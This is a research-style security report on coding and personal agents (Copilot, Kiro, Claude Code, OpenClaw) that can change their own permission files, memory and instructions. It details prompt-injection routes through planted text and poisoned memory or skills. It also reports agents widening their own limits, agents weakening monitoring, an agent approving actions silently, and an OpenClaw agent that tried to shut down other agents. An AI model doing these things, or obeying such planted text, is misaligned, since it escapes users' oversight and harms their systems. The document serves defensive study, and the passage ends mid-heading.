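VS Code had an experimental setting that switched off all of Copilot's approval prompts, and a workspace's settings file could turn it on. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how Copilot could add this setting itself without approval. The setting took effect immediately, and Copilot could then run commands on the developer's machine without asking. An attacker only had to plant instructions in something Copilot would read, such as a source file or a GitHub issue.

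VS Code marked the agent's edits and offered the developer buttons to keep or undo them. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved the file by then, so the "keep" button did nothing. A GitHub researcher tested the same weakness on the list of MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools. VS Code starts some of these programs using commands in the list. Copilot changed one entry, and VS Code launched the substituted program before the researcher could respond to the edit.

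Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. A broader safeguard followed on 11 September in VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). By default, Copilot now had to ask before editing common system folders, files whose names begin with a dot, or anything outside the workspace. The developers also renamed the setting for automatic approval and did not carry over old values, so anyone who wanted automatic approval had to turn it on again and would see a warning. The change should also have disabled any copy of the old setting that an attack had left.

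MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, so a company that searched by product name could have missed it.

BeyondMachines lists CVE numbers for related problems in Cursor, Roo Code, Junie and Zed as well, including one for overwriting the editor's settings in Cursor.

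### Kiro and the list of programs to start

Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two settings that Kiro could change without approval, which Rehberger found when he tested it on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it. Kiro could add entries to the list of commands it was allowed to run without approval, which had much the same effect as Copilot's setting. It could also edit the project's list of MCP servers, and Kiro's harness started any program listed there as soon as the file changed. This second route worked without changing the approval rules. The harness ran the program as part of loading its settings, so the agent never requested a command and no prompt appeared.

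AWS had fixed both flaws by 5 August, in version 0.1.42, and issued no CVE. In October it acknowledged Rehberger's posts in a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025).

In February 2026, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported a very similar flaw in Kiro. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) identifies the unguarded file as a list of MCP servers in the user's home directory, outside the project. The agent's file-writing tool could change the list without approval. Kiro then reloaded the list and started the programs in it with the user's privileges.

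In the demonstration, the user asked Kiro to fetch a web page that looked like ordinary documentation but contained hidden text. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, and the user agreed. It then summarised the documentation and mentioned that it had written a file, without showing its contents. Sometimes a pop-up reported that the server list had changed and asked for approval, but Kiro reloaded the list whatever the user answered.

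The attack worked within one or two attempts, but this probably overstates the danger of a routine request, because the user in the demonstration told Kiro to follow the page's instructions, not just to summarise it. The missing check was still a flaw, since the user had agreed only to fetch a page, not to a new program.

The 2025 fix may have covered only supervised mode, in which the developer reviews the agent's edits. OffSeq's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, a summary of AWS's bulletin, describes the fix as requiring human confirmation in that mode. Fishbein's tests included Autopilot, the default mode for trusted projects, which skips that review. A fix limited to supervised mode would explain why a similar write still worked six months later.

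### What CVE-2026-10591 covers

AWS published CVE-2026-10591 on 2 June 2026. Some accounts treat it as the CVE number for Intezer and Kodem's flaw, but the records do not establish that it is.

MITRE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026) concerns files whose contents another program may run. Its example is the workspace's task file, which lists commands for jobs such as building the project. The editor can run a task automatically when someone opens the folder. Both MITRE's record and AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), credit the security company Cymulate with finding the flaw.

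*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), by researchers at Cymulate, describes how Kiro wrote a task file containing a planted command. Nothing happened when Kiro wrote the file, but the command ran without warning the next time the developer opened the project. The editor asks whether to trust a new folder before it runs anything there. Once the developer has answered, it does not ask again when the task file changes.

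| | Reports from 2025 | Intezer and Kodem | CVE-2026-10591 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by | Rehberger | Fishbein and Segal | Cymulate |
| Date of report | 15 July 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
| File the agent could write | The project's lists of trusted commands and MCP servers | The MCP server list in the user's home directory | Files such as the project's task file |
| What acted on it | Kiro's permission check and its server loader | Kiro's server loader | The editor's task runner |
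| When | At the next command, or when the file changed | When the file changed | When someone opened the folder |
| Fixed in | 0.1.42 | 0.11.130 or earlier | 0.11 |
| CVE number | None | None, according to Fishbein | CVE-2026-10591 |

The two flaws from 2026 have a lot in common. Both involve the same file-writing tool, and one release may have fixed both, since Fishbein's team tested the attack on version 0.10.16 and found it blocked in 0.11.130. MITRE's record also introduces its examples with "such as", so it could also cover the server list.

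But neither MITRE's record nor AWS's bulletin mentions that list, Intezer or Kodem. Fishbein wrote on 20 July, seven weeks after the CVE appeared, that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE for her team's finding. AWS updated the record on 20 October. The new version, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, corrects the affected versions from "below 11" to "below 0.11" but still credits only Cymulate. Most likely, the two teams found the same underlying weakness through different files, and AWS assigned a CVE number only to Cymulate's report.

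CVE-2026-4295 is a different problem, described in AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). It concerns projects that were already malicious when the user opened them, and AWS fixed it in version 0.8.0.

The official classifications also make it harder to see how similar the Copilot and Kiro flaws are. Copilot's record classes its flaw as command injection, in which hostile text becomes part of a command. Kiro's record, CVE-2026-10591, classes its flaw as incorrect permissions on a critical resource. The second class fits both flaws better, because Copilot wrote a valid setting to a file that it should not have been able to change.

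### When writing a file grants authority

In the access matrix, the right to change a settings file is an ordinary "write" entry in the agent's row and the file's column. The harness determines other cells in that row from the file's contents, so an agent that can write to the file can give itself new rights, much as Lampson's "owner" of an object could add rights to that object's column.

The server list and the task file contain no permission rules, but they grant authority too. The editor runs the commands in each file, so anyone who can write to the file can make the editor run a command they choose. Kiro's agent had this authority before any attacker used it.

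Write D for the actions an agent may take directly without approval, and W for the files it may change without approval. For each file f, let E(f) be the actions that other programs would carry out if f had suitable contents, including actions of the agent that the harness would no longer hold back. The agent's authority without approval is then

D ∪ ⋃ E(f), taken over every f in W.

A file f is sensitive if E(f) contains any action outside D. An analyst may have to repeat the calculation, because an action in E(f) can make more files writable. The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model of access control describes this expansion of access formally.

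This definition doesn't depend on which program acts on the file, so a list of sensitive files that covers only the assistant's own settings is incomplete.

| File | What acts on it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's approval setting | Copilot's harness | Remove the approval prompts |
| Kiro's list of trusted commands | Kiro's harness | Let chosen commands run without approval |
| List of MCP servers | The harness or editor that loads it | Start a program |
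| Task file | The editor's task runner | Run a command when someone opens the folder |
| Another assistant's settings | The other assistant | Widen that assistant's permissions |
| Files in the .git folder | Git, the program that tracks versions of the code | Run a program during a Git operation |

Rehberger pointed out the risk that one assistant could change another's settings. Developers often use several assistants on one project, and the assistants' settings are commonly stored in the same folder, so two agents that cannot change their own limits might still be able to change each other's.

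The task file is easy to overlook because its effect is delayed. A tester who stopped watching Kiro at the end of the session would have seen it write a harmless-looking text file. As Kalendarov and colleagues note, the command can also run in any other editor built on VS Code, where Kiro's permission rules don't apply. If the developer shares the file with the rest of the project, the command can run on other developers' machines too.

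Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge a weakness in letting an agent change its own tool list, and Kiro's server list also illustrates it. Adding a tool to that list meant starting a program with the user's full privileges.

### Three origins of an unwanted change

In all of these demonstrations, a stranger wrote hostile text telling the agent to change the settings, and the agent did so with the developer's authority. This is misdirection because developers are entitled to change their own settings, so the intersection rule would have allowed the change.

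An agent can also make the same change by mistake, for example by editing the wrong file or overwriting a whole list of rules instead of adding one entry. According to the VS Code release notes, the new prompts address the risk of an agent "accidentally or maliciously" changing important files.

The remaining source of such edits is the agent's own interpretation of its task. An agent that meets a restriction may treat removing it as part of the job. In Hossain and Mahmud's report, one agent added a directory to its own list of writable locations. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the edit was not a mistake, because it had the effect the agent intended. Rehberger expects agents to do this more often as they learn about configuration options from their own documentation. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine coding and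 that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The origin of an attempted change determines which defences can help. Removing hidden text from web pages works only against hostile text. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at finding a setting that blocks it. A check on the write works in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agent attempted the change.

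An investigator, however, needs to know what led to the edit, and the altered file will look the same whatever the cause. The harness should therefore record what the agent had read, what the user had requested and which actions came just before the edit. A planted instruction would appear in the agent's input. An edit made straight after a refused action, with no such instruction in the input, suggests that the agent was trying to get around the refusal.

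### Remedies and their costs

Ideally, Rehberger says, a person would approve every file change before the agent makes it. This would have stopped all the attacks above if the developer had read each change carefully. But a coding assistant makes many edits, and GitHub's researcher thought approving every action would be tedious. Users who tire of the prompts may turn them off. VS Code's developers had noticed people enabling automatic approval "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences".

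The timing of approval matters as much as the number of prompts. In Kiro's supervised mode, the agent writes to disk as it works, and the developer reviews the changes at the end of the agent's turn. Rejecting them restores the old files but can't undo what a program did after reading the new ones. Kiro's *Privacy and security* describes the mode as "a code review workflow, not a security control".

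With protected paths, the harness prompts the user only before a write to a file on a list. In May 2026, Kiro's list included VS Code's settings folder, the .git folder and any file with the standard name for an MCP server list. Ordinary programming rarely touches these files, so the prompts cause few interruptions. The hard part is keeping the list complete and the check correct. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) records a flaw in how Copilot and VS Code checked file paths, which let an attacker bypass a security feature.

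Protecting a path may also block only one way of changing a file. The security guidance for VS Code warns that its prompts for sensitive edits don't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools. OpenCode's Plan mode had the same weakness. Malware can also bypass the agent and write to its configuration files directly, so a check in the agent's harness cannot stop it. The security company Tenable describes one such worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, which looks for coding assistants' configuration files in the developer's home directory and adds a command that runs whenever a session starts.

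Settings can also be stored outside the workspace, as Rehberger recommended to AWS in 2025 for the list of trusted commands. A project downloaded from a stranger then can't supply its own permission rules. This is not enough by itself, since the list in Intezer and Kodem's report and the file in the GitHub researcher's test were both already outside the workspace, and the agent could still write to them. Another drawback is that a team can no longer share these settings through the project, so each developer has to set them up separately.

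A company can avoid some of that work by managing settings centrally. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes how Copilot fetches these settings from the company's account and applies them to its users. But the settings come from a repository, so a threat model has to cover the people and agents that can write to it. Central control can also limit the choice of tools. Unless an administrator makes an exception, VS Code disables the agents Claude and Codex where Copilot's central controls apply, because those agents cannot enforce them.

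Sandboxing limits the damage when an unwanted change gets through. GitHub recommends running the agent in a container or on a separate machine in the cloud. A program that the agent starts there cannot reach the developer's other files, but it can still use any credentials and network access that the sandbox provides, and useful work often needs both. The sandbox for Copilot sessions allows outgoing connections by default, and it covers supported processes but not every tool. If the sandbox shares the project folder with the developer's machine, an agent can also write a task file in that folder, and the file's command may run outside the sandbox when the developer later opens the folder.

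No single remedy covers everything, so it makes sense to combine several. Kiro's *Permissions* described such a combination by November 2026. Kiro blocks all agent writes to its settings folders in the project and in the user's home directory, and no user rule can override this. It prompts the user before the agent writes to VS Code's settings folder or the .git folder. It stores its permission rules and the user's decisions about trusted projects outside the repository. When its command sandbox is on, the rules for file access also limit which files a command can change.

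It seems right to refuse an agent's edits to its own permission rules but ask the user about edits to a task file. Developers seldom need an agent to change its permission rules, and they can do it by hand. They may well want its help with a task file, so a complete ban there would inconvenience them more.

Kiro is less strict about steering files and skills, which guide the agent's work. Once the user trusts a project, writes to these files follow the user's ordinary rules, so a broad permission to edit files lets the agent change its own instructions without asking the user. These files might not count as sensitive under the definition above, although they can affect how the agent uses its rights in later sessions.

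## Permission prompts whose answers become standing rules

Copilot and Kiro could change their own limits without asking anyone. Users can also change an agent's limits by answering a permission prompt, sometimes without realising it.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts for permission to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the options include "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any text. Both answers let the command run this time, but the second also saves an allow rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. If a command has several parts, one answer can save up to five rules.

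Unlike a one-off approval, a standing approval changes the policy for later actions. In a company, an administrator normally makes policy changes and would consider what else a new rule covers. The user makes the same change in the middle of other work, thinking mostly about the command on the screen.

Even a narrow rule can permit many actions. For example, `npm test` runs a script defined in the project, and coding agents can usually edit project files freely. A standing approval for `npm test` therefore also covers whatever the agent later writes into that script.

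### How a saved answer combines with other rules

*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) models how answers to permission prompts affect a policy over time. A policy R is a collection of rules, each of which pairs a behaviour (allow, ask or deny) with a pattern that matches certain actions. An answer consists of a decision on the pending action and an update u, which turns R into a new policy u(R). A plain "yes" leaves R unchanged.

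Several parts of a harness may read the policy. The permission check refuses commands, for example, and a sandbox may refuse file reads or network connections. M(R) is the set of actions that at least one of these parts refuses. If the developer starts with policy R₀, the original restrictions survive only if

M(Rₜ) ⊇ M(R₀) after every answer t.

An action can pass a check against the current rules only because an earlier answer to a permission prompt changed those rules. Whether a saved approval can cancel a prohibition depends on how the harness resolves conflicts between rules.

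| Agent | Which rule wins when several match | Can a saved approval override the developer's deny rule? |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code's Copilot agent | Any deny rule | No |
| Codex | The strictest rule | No |
| opencode 1.19 | The last rule, and saved approvals come last | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | The rule with the highest priority | Yes, if the deny rule's priority is below 950 |

Suppose a developer using Gemini CLI forbids `git push`, which publishes code, with a rule of priority 900. The agent later asks to run `git tag`, which labels a version of the code, and the developer approves it for all future sessions. Gemini CLI then saves a rule that allows every `git` command, with priority 950. When the agent next tries to push, both rules match, but the saved rule has higher priority, so the push goes ahead.

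Fei and colleagues tested this with deny rules of different priorities. The push always ran when the deny rule's priority was 949 or lower and never ran when it was 950 or higher, because a deny rule wins a tie. A one-time approval of `git tag` did not let the push through.

The saved rule causes harm only because it is both too broad and too highly ranked. Let g(c) be the set of commands that a saved approval of command c covers, π the rank of the saved rule, and D the set of ranks of the developer's deny rules. Saving answers is safe for every possible set of deny rules if and only if

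π ≤ min D for every saved answer, or g(c) = {c} for every command c.

A rule that covers only c cannot override a prohibition, because the harness never prompts for a command it already denies. Nor can a rule that ranks no higher than any deny rule, because the deny rule takes precedence wherever the two overlap. A rule that covers more than c and outranks some deny rule can override a prohibition, because g(c) then contains another command that a developer could have denied at a lower rank.

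This result covers only the permission check. Codex still blocks forbidden commands, but it also uses allow rules to decide which commands may run outside its sandbox. After an approval for Python was saved, a later Python command ran outside the sandbox and sent a project file over the network. The same command stayed inside the sandbox when the approval was for one use only.

### When someone else answers

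During long sessions, developers often let a plugin, an approval service or a phone app answer prompts for them. In Claude Code, these answers can include policy updates, such as deleting a deny rule. Fei and colleagues found that the harness checked only updates that added or replaced allow rules, and that some routes skipped even this check.

In the demonstration, a remote service with no access to the developer's files approved a harmless command and attached to its approval the deletion of a rule protecting a file of secrets. The agent could then read the file. This worked in every run on all the routes tested, but never when the service sent the approval alone. The strict sandbox did not prevent it, because the sandbox takes its limits from the same rules. Afterwards, the settings looked as if the developer had edited them.

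The harness is a confused deputy here, since it changes the settings on behalf of a service that has no right to change them. Few products seem to be exposed at present. Of 70 tools that relay prompts to a phone, web page or chat, five forwarded policy updates, although one was Anthropic's own Remote Control. Only two of the 2,227 marketplace plugins examined sent any, and both chose from updates the harness had suggested.

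The paper also works out which updates a harness could safely accept. If the harness doesn't record who wrote each rule, any deny rule might be the developer's, so it can accept an update only if M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R). If it does record this, it can let each party remove its own restrictions, but it has to check each party's rules separately. Otherwise a plugin could copy the developer's deny rule, delete the original while the copy still blocked the action, and then delete the copy as its own.

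The researchers examined 13 permission designs across ten agent systems, and the theory correctly predicted for each whether the developer's restrictions would survive. They ran nine designs and checked the other four against source code or a policy model. They wrote down their predictions for five designs before the first run, which makes the agreement more convincing.

### How people answer

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied permissions to share personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States through the online panel Prolific and kept 203. Each participant helped train an imaginary assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share data with tools such as a travel-booking service. The options were to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. Five questions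 included data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

In the study, 95.1 per cent of participants chose "always share" at least once, and 97.0 per cent shared unneeded data at least once. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* gives the second figure as about 90 per cent, but in the paper 90 per cent is the proportion who shared too much in at least 15.4 per cent of the requests they saw.

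Participants shared unneeded data 78.2 per cent of the time when they thought the task required it, and refused to share it 62.5 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was unneeded. Many of the bad approvals therefore seem to come from misunderstanding the request rather than indifference to privacy.

The scenarios were hypothetical, so a wrong answer had no consequences, which may have made people careless. But Wu and colleagues asked about privacy concerns at the start, which tends to make people more cautious. Deciding whether to share a passport number also differs from deciding whether to run an unfamiliar command.

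For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

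People probably describe their own behaviour too favourably. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the 97 per cent alone does not prove carelessness. In a controlled test, which is better evidence, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

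The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers whose own work was at risk would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that replaces most of these prompts. Even so, the drop during sessions suggests that repetition makes people less attentive.

### What agents let users control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and reports on trials of five commercial agents. It compares how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into a policy, and how it enforces the policy. Many proposals reduced the work for users, expressed permissions in a formal language, or enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but none did all three.

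Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two others turned users' answers to prompts into policy and gave users no way to prevent or reverse this, so a hurried "yes" could remain in force indefinitely.

The commercial agents did better on changing permissions, with exceptions. Michael and Roesner could not revoke folder access that they had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, in an earlier session. With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user, who could not take responsibility for a decision without knowing that Claude had made it. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, so the behaviour may have changed since. Its causes are uncertain because they could not see the code.

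### Is it worth asking every time?

The case for prompts is that a person stays responsible for what the agent does and may notice a bad action that no rule anticipated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some support from an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task.

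| How participants controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Share of the actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because participants approved actions when prompted. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and of the 148 actions that went ahead despite being beyond the task, they approved 133 themselves. Having rules may have made them feel safe. The groups were also not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group.

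Not every approval was a mistake. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but may have seemed useful to them. Asking people less often did not by itself make them more careful. The model referred all seven of these actions to participants, who blocked no more of them than people who were asked about every action. But eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to matter.

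The argument about responsibility is weaker when the prompt doesn't show what the approval will allow. A developer who approves `git tag` has not knowingly approved `git push`, just as the owner who tagged an issue had not approved its hidden text. Frequent prompts can also lead people to abandon the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant approvals: using a sandbox, which needs configuring for each new capability, or switching off all prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off.

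Asking the user about every action is therefore a poor main defence. It makes more sense to save prompts for uncommon actions with serious consequences that the user can understand from the prompt.

### Repairing the prompt and the rule

Agent harnesses can save narrower rules and make them expire sooner. Saving only the exact command is the safest option, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out, but it means more prompts. In Claude Code, standing approvals for file edits already expire when the session ends, and a standing option is offered only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends treating "always allow" as a one-off approval on a phone, where the user cannot read what the option would allow.

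Users can still undo this caution by writing broad rules themselves. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program.

Prompts can also describe consequences better. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo an action and how, with stronger warnings when they cannot. They also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach, not just one command. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. Clear descriptions should help but are not enough. The prompts in Yan's experiment used plain language, but about a third of the people who approved every action still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

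The right to answer a prompt should be separate from the right to change policy. Fei and colleagues built a check at the step where Claude Code applies and saves updates. If an answer contains an update that could weaken a restriction, the check rejects the whole answer. The check has to cover the sandbox too, because a filter that protected only deny rules failed to preserve a sandbox restriction in more than a third of 20,000 simulated runs. The full check stopped the attacks and still let legitimate answers save ordinary allow rules. It is probably the easiest of these repairs to justify, because it inconveniences users so little. Until harnesses adopt it, a company can put important deny rules in centrally managed settings, which no answer can change.

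Automated reviewers reduce the number of questions, in some cases by predicting the user's answer from earlier ones. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' standing choices with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but it approved 15.2 per cent of the requests that participants had refused. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a system that learns from them could make standing rules out of approvals the user gave without paying attention.

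Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a model to judge the risk of each action. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. The test used only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the model blocks harmless ones. Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

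For routine commands, the reviewer seems clearly better than a tired person. But it is still a model, and attackers can look for actions it will approve. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7 per cent even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Fixed deny rules and a sandbox are therefore still necessary, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

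## OpenClaw: a personal agent that rewrites its own instructions and memory

The makers of Copilot and Kiro eventually decided to block an agent's edits to its own settings or put them before the user. By contrast, OpenClaw, the personal agent that the altered Cline release installed, is meant to rewrite the files that guide it, because that is how it learns what its owner wants.

OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. It runs continuously on a machine the owner controls and starts the usual agent loop whenever it receives an event, such as a message from the owner, a call from another service or a scheduled job. The agent can use the owner's files, command line, email, calendar and online accounts, so it has roughly the owner's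 authority.

By default, OpenClaw also runs commands without asking for approval. Its *Security trust model* describes this as a deliberate design choice ("intentional UX"). The choice is reasonable for the intended setting of one owner or a team whose members trust each other. But everyone who can message the agent shares its authority, and the same page advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

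### The files that make up the agent

Most of what shapes the agent's behaviour is stored in a folder called the workspace. The table below combines the file list in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* with the three groups that *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses to study attacks on OpenClaw.

| File | What it holds | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Identity |
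| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Identity |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style | Identity |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Identity |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Knowledge |
| The skills folder | Guidance for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts | Capability |

OpenClaw loads the agent's rules, persona and owner profile at the start of every session. It loads the long-term memory only in private sessions with the owner, which protects the owner's secrets in group chats but doesn't protect the memory from false entries. All these files are plain text. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) points out that the agent can modify all its instruction files, including its operating rules.

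Pirch and colleagues stress that these files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so any safety advice they contain works only while the model follows it. Settings that control permissions, such as whether commands need approval, are in a separate file outside the workspace.

OpenClaw's developers try to keep the agent from changing those settings. The agent has a tool for adjusting some of them, and until April 2026 the tool blocked changes only to settings on a hand-written list. The list fell behind as the developers added settings, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026). A hijacked model could therefore make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands, used the network or forwarded credentials. Version 2026.4.23 lets the model change only a few named settings.

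The advisory treats the flaw as serious because the model is "not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's design. That principle is right, but the default setup undermines it. An agent with an unrestricted command line can presumably edit the settings file directly, much as OpenCode could change files from the command line in its Plan mode. Preventing this requires a sandbox or a separate account.

### Why the agent edits itself

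OpenClaw's agent can update its files and load them again, so its owner doesn't have to explain the same preferences every morning. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for the persona file, contains instructions for the agent to read and update its files, along with the line "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user when it changes the file, but nothing enforces this.

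The files are writable by design. People install OpenClaw partly because it adapts to them, and a patch that made the files read-only would limit that. But a sentence in these files can come from the owner, the agent's own summary or a stranger's email, and the model receives all three as equally authoritative.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a remembered sentence influences an agent. They put a harmless writing convention in the agent's memory, that each document should include a short review of risks and assumptions, and then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't call for one. The agent added the review in 14 tasks. It never did so when the convention was absent from memory or the user's request overruled it. Adding a second note to memory that discouraged unrequested additions reduced the number to four. An owner can therefore counter a planted habit,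 but has to guess in advance what someone might plant.

Writing something to memory also removes evidence of where it came from. If the agent summarises a supplier's letter in MEMORY.md, the next session loads the summary as one of the agent's own notes, and the provenance graph no longer includes the supplier. This is delayed misdirection, so the intersection rule doesn't stop it, and the supplier need not be involved when the harm occurs.

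The control surface can extend beyond the owner's machine. Maiti recounts a case from a laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, in which someone other than the owner persuaded an OpenClaw agent to write a "constitution" with them. The agent's memory linked to the constitution, which was kept in an online document that outsiders could edit. New instructions were later added to the document, presented as holidays with their own customs. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. A monitor that checked only the memory file would have found a link but no hostile instructions.

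### The April 2026 experiment

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on a running copy of OpenClaw. They connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the local file system, and sent it messages through Telegram. Nobody lost money or data, because Stripe ran in test mode and the researchers controlled every email address.

The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks of private information, such as a passport scan, medical notes or customer records. The others were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding all recent charges, permanently deleting emails or wiping the agent's own workspace.

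Each model faced 88 cases. Twelve were baseline cases, one per outcome, with nothing planted. The researchers planted false knowledge in another 24, altered the identity files in 26 and installed a malicious skill in 26. In 64 of these 76 attack cases, the planting and the later request took place in separate sessions, so only the files connected them. In the other 12, all knowledge cases, the researchers planted the false context earlier in the same conversation. They ran each case five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

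| Kind of poisoning (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

A knowledge attack added to the agent's memory a false record that the owner regularly issued refunds in bulk. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking, although it had asked for confirmation when the record was absent. An identity attack added the attacker's web address to the owner's profile as a backup location, and the agent uploaded credentials there when asked to make a backup. A capability attack used a skill for looking up the computer's internet address. The skill's description was harmless,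 but its script also deleted the workspace, and the agent could run the script without reading it.

An attack through the files needs two things to happen, so its chance of success is roughly

P(harm) = P(the text gets in) × P(the agent acts on it, once it is in).

For identity attacks on Opus 4.6, these factors were 65.4 and 60.8 per cent in the separate tests. Their product is about 40 per cent, close to the 33.1 per cent measured from end to end. The formula covers one later request, but text that stays in the file can take effect again in each new session, unlike an instruction injected through an ordinary web page.

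Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture and not in particular models. This seems right for scripts. Malicious ones succeeded in at least 98 per cent of runs on three models, and in 77.1 per cent on GPT-5.4, which occasionally read a script and refused to run it. The conclusion is less convincing for text, where the choice of model mattered much more. Instructions hidden in a skill's description worked 75 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 per cent on Opus 4.6. But even Opus acted on false entries in its long-term memory in 80 per cent of runs.

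A more serious problem with the figures for getting text in is that the researchers planted knowledge and changed identity files by sending the agent messages, as its owner would. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) objects that this assumes a very powerful attacker, since a user's request to edit a file is hard to regard as harmful. The agent is supposed to record what its owner appears to tell it. The April experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens once the files contain something false, but weak evidence of how easily a stranger could put it there.

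The researchers also tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5: adding safety facts to the agent's memory, adding safety principles to its operating rules, and installing a skill with a checklist for it to go through before any consequential action.

| Defence (Sonnet 4.5, April 2026) | Knowledge attacks | Identity attacks | Capability attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
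| Safety principles in the rules | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist skill | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist was the strongest defence, but capability attacks still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 capability cases, so about 54 per cent would have remained even if the checklist had stopped every text-based attack. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent did not open it unprompted, and knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time.

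### The file-protection test

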